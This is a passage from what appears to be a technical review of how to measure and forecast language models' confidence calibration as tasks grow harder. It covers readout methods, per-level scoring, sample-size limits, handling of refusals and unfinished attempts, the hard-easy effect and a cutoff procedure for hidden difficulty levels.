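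The probability of "True" measures how the model judges an answer it can see. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), for example, the model chooses between labelled options, and its confidence is the probability of the label for "True". This method isn't necessarily better than asking for a percentage. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several readouts, using versions that ask the model whether it can answer a question before it tries. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.47 and its token probabilities 0.60, where lower is better. Random numbers would have scored 0.31.

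Fitting a curve that maps confidence to accuracy on graded answers cut both scores to about 0.03. But much of that improvement probably comes from adjusting for the model's low accuracy on SimpleQA. An experimenter also can't fit such a curve at a level whose answers are hidden.

Sampled agreement measures how consistent a model is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The largest group's share of the samples is the confidence, and its answer is the one to mark. Grouping is trivial for multiplication, because two numbers either match or don't. The paper also offers a theory of when this confidence is calibrated.

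Agreement between samples has two problems as a measure of confidence on hard synthetic tasks. A model that makes the same carrying mistake every time has 100% agreement and is always wrong. And if ten samples give ten different answers, agreement is still 10%. With ten samples, measured confidence therefore exceeds accuracy by at least 10 points at any level where the model never succeeds, even if its answers are random. Using 20 samples halves this minimum but doubles the compute.

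A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs marked answers to learn from. In a hide-and-reveal test, those answers may come only from the lower levels. A probe can also pick up surface cues, such as the length of the numbers. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, probes at the earliest layer where they became informative did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Pairs of questions that look alike but differ in difficulty are a good way to check whether a probe relies on surface cues.

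Ghosh and colleagues also compared three of the readouts on 842 questions with all three available. Sampled agreement had the best Brier score, 0.147, against 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement, 0.033 against 0.068, but mainly because after recalibration it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%, which made it poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the budget allows only one readout, a stated percentage is the practical choice for most models, with sampled agreement on a subset of questions as a check.

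### Asking before or after the attempt

An experimenter can ask for confidence before the model attempts a question or after it has answered. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these are estimates of two different quantities:

before = P(correct | question)

after = P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a particular multiplication problem in seven out of ten attempts. Before an attempt, the best possible confidence is 70%. After answering, a model that could spot its own mistakes would give 100% to the seven right answers and 0% to the three wrong ones.

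The two therefore need to be scored differently. Even when the 70% is exactly right, its average Brier score against single attempts is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Against the success rate over many attempts, its score is zero, the best possible. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by the average of *μ*(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the success rate on each question. They estimated *μ* from 100 attempts per question. The calibration gap needs no such correction, because single outcomes and success rates have the same average.

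Finlay and colleagues trained two models to give both estimates. They rewarded the first estimate for matching the success rate over a group of attempts, and the second for matching the outcome of the individual attempt. When they swapped these targets, the larger model's ECE on mathematics questions rose from 0.022 to 0.087, while the smaller model's fell slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024. The evidence for pairing each estimate with its original target is therefore mixed on familiar questions, though it was more consistent on other subjects.

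*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested confidence estimates that models had not been trained to give. The researchers asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt, and warned them that a failure could be very costly. Every model still predicted more successes than it achieved, though most could tell the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate. Experiments that use multiplication need the same precaution.

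A model's confidence estimates do not always improve as it works. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in existing code. They allowed each model up to 70 tool calls per repair and asked for a new estimate after every call and again after submission. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on repairs they would complete, but they also gained it slowly on repairs they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submission than after the first call.

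Results for more recent models are also mixed. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage before and after each answer. On mathematics, Sonnet's AUROC rose from 0.50 before answering, no better than chance, to 0.79 afterward. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE improved from 0.48 to 0.29, while Sonnet's worsened from 0.34 to 0.47. Since the timing of the question can change which model looks better calibrated, experimenters should collect both estimates, or at least never mix them.

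Feedback on earlier questions can also change a model's later confidence, so each question in a calibration test should start a new conversation. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model had a one-half chance of being able to do each task. The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted. Some, including the Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts, but every model kept predicting success more than half the time.

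The contracts also provide some evidence that stated percentages are meaningful. The models mostly accepted contracts when their estimate was above a consistent threshold, and declined them otherwise. This conflicts with what Ghosh and colleagues found in much smaller models. An experimenter could find out whether a particular model does this by adding a few such choices to the test.

### Why each level needs its own scores

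Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions and states 60% confidence every time.

| Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level | 90% | 60% | −30 points | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Hard level | 30% | 60% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Across both levels, the model is right 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence, so its pooled ECE is zero. But it is underconfident by 30 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 points on the hard ones, so the pooled score does not predict its calibration error on the hard level.

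Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, prove that a classifier with two possible answers can have an ECE of zero while its confidence is wrong by an average of 25 points across the values of some other variable. The possible error approaches 50 points as the number of answers grows. In one of the milder cases they found in practice, a network that predicted heart disease had an ECE of only 0.74% but was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones.

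To fix this, they group cases by the variable instead of by confidence, then average the absolute gaps. With difficulty level as the variable, the example scores 0.30 instead of zero. If a model is overconfident at every level and at every confidence, no gaps cancel and the two measures agree.

Even when the Brier score is calculated separately for each level, part of it depends on accuracy alone. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the score for a model with constant confidence as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. In the example, the squared gap is 0.09 at both levels, while *a*(1 − *a*) is 0.09 at the easy level and 0.21 at the hard one, so the difference between the scores of 0.18 and 0.30 comes entirely from accuracy. Printing *a*(1 − *a*) beside each Brier score helps, because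 a model would get that score by stating the level's accuracy every time.

Accuracy also distorts comparisons between models. If two models always state 90%, the one that gets more questions right has the lower ECE, although they express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that controlling for accuracy often reversed which of two models looked better calibrated. Synthetic tasks make accuracy easy to control for, unlike ordinary benchmarks. If one model gets half its answers right on five-digit problems and another gets half right on eight-digit problems, the experimenter can compare their confidence at those two levels.

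Pooling also inflates AUROC, as with the model whose confidence reflects only the average success rate for each number of digits. If the model in the example learned to give 90% confidence on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, its AUROC would still be 0.5 within each level but 0.81 when pooled.

### Levels where nearly every answer is right or wrong

At a level where the model gets nothing right, the gap equals its mean confidence, the Brier score is the mean of its squared confidence, and AUROC is undefined. With one correct answer in 100 questions, AUROC is defined but depends entirely on how the model's confidence in that answer ranks against its confidence in the other 99.

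At a level where a model gets every answer wrong, always giving 0% confidence produces a gap, ECE and Brier score of zero. A model that detected each of its wrong answers would get the same scores. Easier levels distinguish the two, because where the model gets 90% right, always giving 0% leaves a gap of −90 points. Similarly, a model that always gives 100% scores perfectly at levels where it makes no mistakes.

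Accuracy also limits the size of the gap. At 5% accuracy, a model can be overconfident by up to 95 points but underconfident by at most five. A model whose confidence was unrelated to difficulty would therefore tend to look underconfident on easy levels and overconfident on hard ones. As well as measuring the gap, an experimenter should check whether mean confidence falls as accuracy does.

### How many questions each level needs

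The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* questions is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, this gives the 5 percentage points mentioned earlier, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. If confidence is constant, the gap between confidence and accuracy has the same standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Differences between levels are harder to detect. With 100 questions at each of two levels and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 7 points. The change itself can be smaller than that. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports the advance confidence of three models on an easier and a harder set of computer tasks. From the easier set to the harder one, the gap rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and from 38 to 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. Measuring such a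 change with a standard error of 1 point would take about 5,000 questions per level, with one attempt at each.

Repeated attempts are only a partial substitute for more questions. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, asking each one ten times provides no more information about the model's accuracy at that difficulty level than asking each one once.

A model that gets none of 100 questions right may still have a true accuracy above zero. If its accuracy is *a*, it gets every question wrong with probability (1 − *a*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *a* is about 3%. The upper 95% bound on its accuracy is therefore about 3%, or roughly 3/*n* for *n* questions. A mean confidence of 2% on these questions is consistent with good calibration, while a mean confidence of 20% would imply overconfidence by at least about 17 points.

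ECE needs more data because it divides the answers into bins and takes absolute values, so random errors in either direction look like miscalibration. Dai and colleagues showed a similar effect in their simulated worlds, where the estimated error was positive even for the exact probabilities. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.10. An experimenter can find this figure for any set of confidences by repeatedly simulating outcomes with those probabilities and averaging the resulting ECEs.

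Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that this is a fundamental limit. Wang proves that, in the worst case, the error in an estimate of ECE shrinks no faster than

(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3),

apart from a constant and a slowly changing logarithmic factor. Here *m* is the number of marked answers, *ε* is the model's error rate, and *L* limits how steeply the gap can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many answers instead of four. On MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.028 for ECE and 0.006 for accuracy. That would make calibration 4.7 times harder to verify.

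The direction of this result is sound, but the figures are rough. With Wang's own inputs for MMLU (an error rate of 0.16 and *L* = 1.4), the formula gives 0.025 instead of 0.028. Comparing the formula's result with the accuracy figure also can't give a precise ratio, because the proof doesn't determine the constant in front of the formula, which Wang sets to 1, while the accuracy figure is two ordinary standard errors.

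The limit also assumes the worst possible pattern of miscalibration. Wang estimated the ECE of Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU at 0.118, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.124, which is much narrower than the limit. That interval comes from resampling the same answers, so it can miss errors caused by the bins, and it doesn't contradict the proof. But it suggests that calibration can be easier to measure in real models than in the worst case.

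Most importantly for a test with levels, the limit applies to ECE but not to the calibration gap, which is a simple average. If a model is overconfident at every stated confidence, its ECE equals its gap and is about as easy to estimate as the gap. Estimating ECE takes the extra data when the model is overconfident at some confidences and underconfident at others.

Wang's analysis focuses on models that rarely make mistakes, so it is only a loose guide to hard levels. If its formula held at 50% accuracy with *L* = 1, measuring ECE to within 5 points would take about 4,000 questions, while a 95% interval of ±5 points around the gap would take 400. Generating thousands of questions costs almost nothing, so the main cost is running the model on them. If the budget allows only a few hundred questions per level, the gap should be the main result.

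More data can't help if nobody marks the answers. As Wang points out, a method that sees only the questions, answers and confidences must give the same estimate whether the answers are right or wrong. Any conclusion about an unmarked level therefore needs an assumption that links it to marked levels.

### Refusals, abandoned attempts and cut-off answers

Some attempts end without an answer because the model refuses, gives up or runs out of space. Including or excluding these attempts can change the gap between confidence and accuracy a great deal. Suppose a model states 70% confidence for all 100 hard questions beforehand, then finishes 60 and gets 30 right, with a mean confidence of 70% in its finished answers. The gap is 20 percentage points on the finished questions, but 40 points on all 100 if unfinished attempts count as wrong.

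| How the experimenter treats the 40 unfinished attempts | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Counts them as wrong, with 0% confidence | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Counts them as wrong, with the 70% stated beforehand | 30% | 70% | +40 points |

The last row is the right one for confidence stated before the attempt, provided that the question covered the chance of not finishing. In their software repair tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked how likely the model was to succeed with its remaining tool calls, so running out of calls counted as a failure. The model needs to know the limit in advance, because otherwise it is estimating its success under different conditions.

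When a model states its confidence after answering, an unfinished attempt has no confidence to score. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the remaining questions may be an easier subset. Before calculating scores, Finlay and colleagues discarded replies that were malformed, lacked the required confidence format or got stuck in repetitive loops. If such failures become more common as questions get harder, leaving them out will make accuracy appear to fall more slowly from level to level than it does, and can hide growing overconfidence. Reports should therefore show the share of unfinished attempts at each level next to the gap.

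Unlike a cut-off answer, a refusal can indicate low confidence, but counting it as 0% goes too far. Under the scoring rule that Ghosh and colleagues used, a model should pass whenever its confidence is below two-thirds, so a pass could mean 5% or 60%. The simplest solution is to require a best guess and a percentage on every question. If a model still refuses, the experimenter can calculate the gap with and without the refusals, and draw a conclusion about overconfidence only if it holds either way.

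## What happens to confidence as tasks get harder

When a task gets harder, most language models become less confident, but their confidence falls less than their accuracy. The cleanest measurement of this comes from LifeEval, a set of questions that Michael and colleagues designed to vary in difficulty while the task stays the same.

### LifeEval

Each LifeEval question describes a person by sex and an age already reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If it guesses 78 and the margin is 5 years, the guess is correct if he dies aged 73 to 83.

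US life tables give *q*ᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For a guess *k* and a margin *r*, the chance of being right is

Σ *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, summed over the ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *S*ᵢ is the chance of surviving from the age in the question to age *i*. Michael and colleagues compared the model's confidence with this probability, not with the death of any particular person. Each answer therefore has an exact calibration gap, free of the chance variation that forces most tests to use hundreds of questions per level.

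With the one-year margin, the hardest setting, the 11 models' confidence averaged 34.2% but their true chance of being right was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. With the 20-year margin, the easiest setting, their confidence averaged 80.5% and their true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people in 1977. Many models rounded their confidence to the nearest 5%, but rounding moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, which is too little to explain either gap.

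Michael and colleagues also fitted a line for each model to show how its gap changed with difficulty. They defined a question's difficulty *d* as 1 minus the chance of being right with the best possible guess. A model that always makes the best guess has an accuracy of 1 − *d*, so if its confidence is *c*,

gap = *c* − (1 − *d*) = *c* + *d* − 1.

The line has a slope of 1 if confidence (*c*) never changes, because each extra point of difficulty then adds a point to the gap, and a slope of 0 if confidence falls point for point with accuracy. A slope of 0.73 means confidence falls by only about 27 points for every 100 points of accuracy lost.

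| Model | Type | Mean chance of being right | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
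| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |
| Average of all six chat models | | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.732 |
| Average of all five reasoning models | | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.168 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so nearly all the models guessed well. They differed mainly in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average, and its slope of almost exactly 1 means the margin hardly affected its confidence. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o had the same mean confidence, but GPT-4o's varied more with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved like a reasoning model, although the study classed it as a chat model. Without it, the chat average would be 0.84.

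The reasoning models might have done well because they recalled the life tables from training. Michael and colleagues used another model to check every response for signs of this. The check found strong evidence in 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses, and that model's slope was still only 0.18, so a model can have a low slope without recalling the tables. Recall may still have helped o3, whose slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41 on the 36 questions where the check found no evidence of it.

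Two features of LifeEval limit what it shows about hard computation. Its difficulty comes from irreducible chance, since nobody can predict the year of a stranger's death, so it doesn't test whether a model notices its own mistakes. The question also states the margin, which makes the difficulty easy to see. If chat models adjust their confidence too little even then, they could easily do worse when the difficulty is hidden.

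### Tasks that require computation

Michael and colleagues also used 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The puzzles have no difficulty levels, but they were hard for some models and easy for others. Llama 3.1 8B got 34% right with a mean confidence of 89%, while OpenAI's o3 got 97% right with a mean confidence of 82%.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found many models overconfident on the ProofGrid task that asks for the missing steps in a chain of equations. They concluded that accepting only answers above a confidence threshold would be unreliable. On other tasks, models often wrote proofs with incorrect steps that they rejected when shown those steps on their own. Models therefore have access to some of the information needed for better confidence estimates, at least when they check one step at a time.

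The number of people in a knights and knaves puzzle sets its difficulty. Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C²GSPG*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training it on the puzzles. It solved 12% of those with three people, 13% with four, 2% with five, 2% with six and none with seven. Its overall accuracy was 5.8% and its ECE was 0.705, which together imply a mean confidence of at least 64%. Even if the model had been 100% confident on every puzzle with three or four people, its confidence on the larger ones must have averaged at least 41%, and it solved about 1% of those.

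This overconfidence is partly due to how Liu and colleagues measured confidence. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9, although the chance of producing that exact response is about 0.00003. A response twice as long would also score 0.9. Extra steps therefore lower this measure only if they make the individual tokens less predictable.

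When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had their model predict a program's state further ahead, its confidence fell along with its accuracy, but some predictions stayed much more accurate than others. Averaged over one to ten lines ahead, the model correctly predicted which line would run next 95% of the time, but the values of the variables only 67% of the time.

The same experiment shows a weakness in using confidence to choose between short and long jumps. To work out a program's final output, the model could jump ahead by up to ten lines at a time, always taking the prediction with the highest probability. It got 61% of outputs right. A search with access to the correct answers found a successful series of jumps for 70% of the programs. So for about one program in ten, a successful series existed, but the model's most confident predictions led to a wrong output.

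In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) measured the probability that small models gave to individual correct digits in multiplication problems, averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. For Llama 2-13B, the probability of the correct first digit was 0.84 with two-digit numbers and 0.86 with five-digit ones, while the probability of the correct last digit fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

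The models predict the first digit of a product better than the last, even though the last is easier to calculate. The last digit of 592 × 392 needs only 2 × 2, while the first can depend on the whole calculation. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models estimate the first digit by rounding, as in 600 × 400. When they supplied the correct earlier digits, the probability of the correct last digit in five-digit problems rose from 0.13 to 0.43, although the last digit can be calculated without them. The model's predictions therefore depend on whether its answer has been correct so far.

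These figures give the probability the model assigned to the correct digit, not to the digit it chose, so they don't measure calibration. A model that puts 13% on the right digit might put 80% on a wrong one. The study also used only ten problems for each combination of lengths, and the models it tested are now very old.

Models don't always become overconfident on harder computation. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a choice and its probability without writing any reasoning. The models did arithmetic at eight difficulty levels, including multiplication and percentages, by clicking one of two to four buttons. Accuracy averaged 91.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) was only 2.6%. That ECE pools all eight levels, so it may hide miscalibration at individual levels. Two of the models had also been trained to give calibrated probabilities.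 Adding a false claim to the page raised mean ECE above 36%.

### How the readout and prompt change the direction

A model can look overconfident by one measure of its confidence and underconfident by another. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same questions. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the average token probability. For Gemma-3-4B, which got 16% of the questions right, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probabilities. Every model was still overconfident when a differently worded prompt asked for a percentage. In the worst cases, models had low accuracy and widely spread token probabilities but stated high confidence.

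Michael and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o and two Llama models, whose token probabilities tended to be higher than their stated confidence. This is probably because their prompt had the models reason before answering. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer is C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful. Token probabilities can reflect uncertainty about the answer only if the model hasn't already written it down.

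Written reasoning can also make a well-calibrated model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, and measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed. On mathematics problems, the models were well calibrated when prompted to answer immediately but underconfident when prompted to reason step by step.

The reason is that the graded answer was the most common one among 50 samples. Suppose each step of a calculation has a 2% chance of going wrong, and the mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. After ten steps, 82% of the samples are right, and after 50 steps, 36% are. The right answer is still the most common, so the graded answer is correct every time. At 50 steps, the model is therefore underconfident about the most common answer by 64 points, the gap between 36% and 100%. But 36% is exactly the success rate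 of a single attempt.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers can fall even when questions get easier. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate on questions with more correct answers, yet less confident under most of the methods tested. For example, a model asked for a prime factor of 8,051 might say 83 half the time and 97 the other half, so it would always be right but show only 50% agreement. An experimenter should therefore keep the number of valid answers the same at every difficulty level, or count all valid answers as the same answer.

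Measures of confidence also differ in how closely they follow difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. They asked each problem in seven equivalent forms, for example in Chinese or as a dialogue. The more a model's answers varied between forms, the harder the problem tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 on two sets of problems. For the model's average uncertainty about the next token, the correlations on the same two sets were only 0.26 and 0.24. These correlations measure how well each method ranks problems by difficulty, not whether it is calibrated.

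### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation of the hard-easy effect. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A small example shows how this can happen without any bias toward high confidence.

Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, and a test set contains equal numbers of each. The model correctly classifies questions of both types as easy or hard three times out of four. Three-quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are therefore easy, so it gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of that group right. It gets 45% of the questions it classifies as hard right. If its stated confidence is 75% for the first group and 45% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

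| Questions | Share that seem easy (75% confidence) | Share that seem hard (45% confidence) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 25% | 67.5% | 90% | −22.5 points |
| Hard | 25% | 75% | 52.5% | 30% | +22.5 points |

Within each level, however, the model is miscalibrated. Its confidence falls by 15 points while its accuracy falls by 60. The resulting slope of 0.75 is about the same as the average chat model's on LifeEval. The model couldn't do better without a clearer impression of each question's difficulty.

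This explanation fits hidden difficulty better than visible difficulty. The margin is given in every LifeEval question, and the number of digits is visible in a multiplication problem. If confidence still lags, the noise must come later, when the model turns what it has read into a confidence number. Reasoning seems to help with that step. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

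Noise alone also leaves the average gap at zero, as in the table. The reasoning models' average gap on LifeEval was close to zero, but the chat models were overconfident by 14 points on average. The chat models' overconfidence may arise because a model's confidence regresses toward its success rate on the questions it is usually asked, rather than its success rate on the test. A model that is usually right 80% of the time would then be overconfident on any unusually hard test.

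*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on visual tasks, such as comparing sizes, in which the researchers could make the difference larger or smaller. Among questions of similar difficulty, the model was more often right when the numerical scores behind its answer showed more confidence. This is some evidence that the model's confidence contains information about individual answers as well as about the difficulty level.

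*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) is less encouraging. Across 20 models and six benchmarks, it found that confidence on knowledge questions mostly reflected a shared sense of which questions were hard. The models couldn't predict where they would do better or worse than other models. Results on reasoning tasks were more complicated, but showed no clearer sign that models could predict this. If confidence depends on how hard a question is for models in general, weak models will tend to be overconfident and strong ones underconfident on the same questions. The LSAT results for Llama 3.1 8B and o3 fit this.

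### Training that rewards confident answers

Another explanation is that training teaches models to sound sure of themselves. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, so if raters prefer confident answers, the models will learn to give them.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with two versions trained further. One had learned to imitate example answers, and the other had then also learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Because each version builds on the previous one, the preference training probably caused the difference. But the experiment measured how often sampled answers agreed, so it doesn't show that the training changed the model's stated confidence.

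Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, has had mixed results. Liu and colleagues present overconfidence as a common result of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Yet when they used it to train the small Qwen model on knights and knaves, accuracy rose from 6% to 38% and ECE fell from 0.71 to 0.50. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence, estimated from these figures, rose from about 76% to 88%, a smaller increase than in accuracy. A similar calculation for another small model on mathematics problems puts mean confidence at about 92% before GRPO and 93% after. In both cases, most of the overconfidence existed before GRPO.

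A general reward for confidence also doesn't explain why models are underconfident on easy questions. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, o3 was right 98% of the time, but its mean confidence was 76%. Such a reward doesn't explain the reasoning models' low slopes on LifeEval either.

It does fit models whose confidence hardly varies, including some newer ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a young author's writing. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5. Claude Fable 5 averaged 68, with a standard deviation of 7 and a weak correlation between confidence and correctness. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The task had no difficulty levels, but a model that reports nearly the same confidence every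 time will have a slope close to 1 wherever its accuracy falls.

### Whether a model can foresee its answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ask why a model that nobody trained to report confidence should be calibrated at all. Their theory concerns agreement among a base model's sampled answers.

Suppose that on the questions where 70% of a base model's samples agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by giving slightly less probability to the most common answer on all those questions. Training rewards better prediction, so the model should already have learned any easy correction of this kind. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would improve its predictions. They assume that training finds the easy corrections, and have only partial proofs of this.

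The correction is easy only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed, because it has to adjust the probability of its first word before it has written anything. When asked for the capital of France, the model can predict that most of its answers will be some version of "Paris". It can't predict the result of a long calculation until it has done the calculation, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on such tasks.

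They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even on the hard questions in SimpleQA, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. So the hard-easy effect does not appear in every kind of confidence. Models with further training were often overconfident. When they reasoned step by step, they showed the hard-easy effect, with underconfidence on school mathematics and overconfidence on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

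In a more direct test of the mechanism, researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a base model's answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the more accurately the add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. The check doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so researchers could also run it on questions whose answers nobody has marked. But the theory covers only questions like those in the training data, which may exclude very long multiplications and open research problems.

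### What each explanation predicts as steps are added

The three explanations make different predictions for a task such as multiplication, where longer numbers add steps.

| Explanation | Confidence as steps are added | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy signal of accuracy | Falls more slowly than accuracy | Negative at easy levels, positive at hard ones |
| Reward for sounding sure | Stays high | Small at easy levels, then grows by nearly as much as accuracy falls |
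| Foreseeable answers, base model answering at once | Sampled agreement falls with accuracy while the model can foresee its answers | Near zero, then unpredictable |
| Foreseeable answers, with written reasoning | Sampled agreement can separate from accuracy | Either sign |

To tell them apart, an experimenter could give multiplication problems at the same difficulty levels to a base model and a preference-trained version of it. Each would answer some problems immediately and others with written reasoning, and the experimenter would record its stated confidence and how often its sampled answers agree. If only the trained version's confidence stays high, that would point to the training. If confidence lags by a similar amount in both versions, even when they answer immediately, a noisy signal would be more likely.

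The explanations also matter for forecasts based on fitted curves. If confidence lags behind accuracy by a steady proportion, that proportion can be measured on easy levels and a fitted curve can extend it to harder ones. When confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers with written reasoning, the gap between confidence and accuracy can change much more suddenly. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of error per step, suppose one particular wrong answer always gets 15% of the samples. At 50 steps, the right answer gets 36% and wins every time, so the model is underconfident by 64 points. At 100 steps, the right answer gets 13%, so the wrong answer wins every time and the model is overconfident by 15 points. Graded answers from tasks of up to 50 steps would show only growing underconfidence.

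## Forecasting calibration beyond the levels that were checked

In a hide-and-reveal test, a forecast is informative only if the experimenter makes it before seeing the hidden marks and compares it with simpler guesses.

### The cutoff procedure

Suppose a model has attempted several hundred problems at each of six lengths: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 steps. The experimenter then does the following:

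1. Choose a cutoff, such as 40 steps, and hide the marks for all longer problems. The model should already fail fairly often at some of the checked levels, because near-perfect results show little about how accuracy will fall.
2. Fit one curve to accuracy and another to mean confidence, using only the levels up to the cutoff.
3. Extend both curves and subtract accuracy from confidence. Write down the resulting calibration gap for each hidden level, with an interval.
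4. Reveal the marks, and compare the forecast's error with the errors of simple baselines.
5. Move the cutoff to 80 steps, then to 160, and repeat.

Confidence and accuracy need separate curves because difficulty can affect them differently. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several solutions. With brief reasoning, models stayed highly confident on more complex problems while the share of solutions they found dropped sharply. With long reasoning, their confidence fell too. The gap between confidence and accuracy can also widen while accuracy falls faster, then narrow if confidence keeps falling after accuracy has reached zero, and a straight line fitted to the gap would miss this change.

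To get an interval, the experimenter can redraw the marked questions at random a thousand times, with repeats allowed, and refit the curves each time. The middle 95% of the resulting forecasts is an interval that accounts for the noise from having a limited number of questions, but not for the risk that the curve has the wrong shape. Fitting at least two plausible curves and using an interval wide enough for both is therefore safer.

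A fitted curve is worth using only if it beats two baselines. One keeps the gap between confidence and accuracy the same as at the last checked level. The other keeps confidence the same and subtracts the forecast accuracy from it. The second baseline would work well for a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly varied with difficulty when Michael and colleagues tested it.

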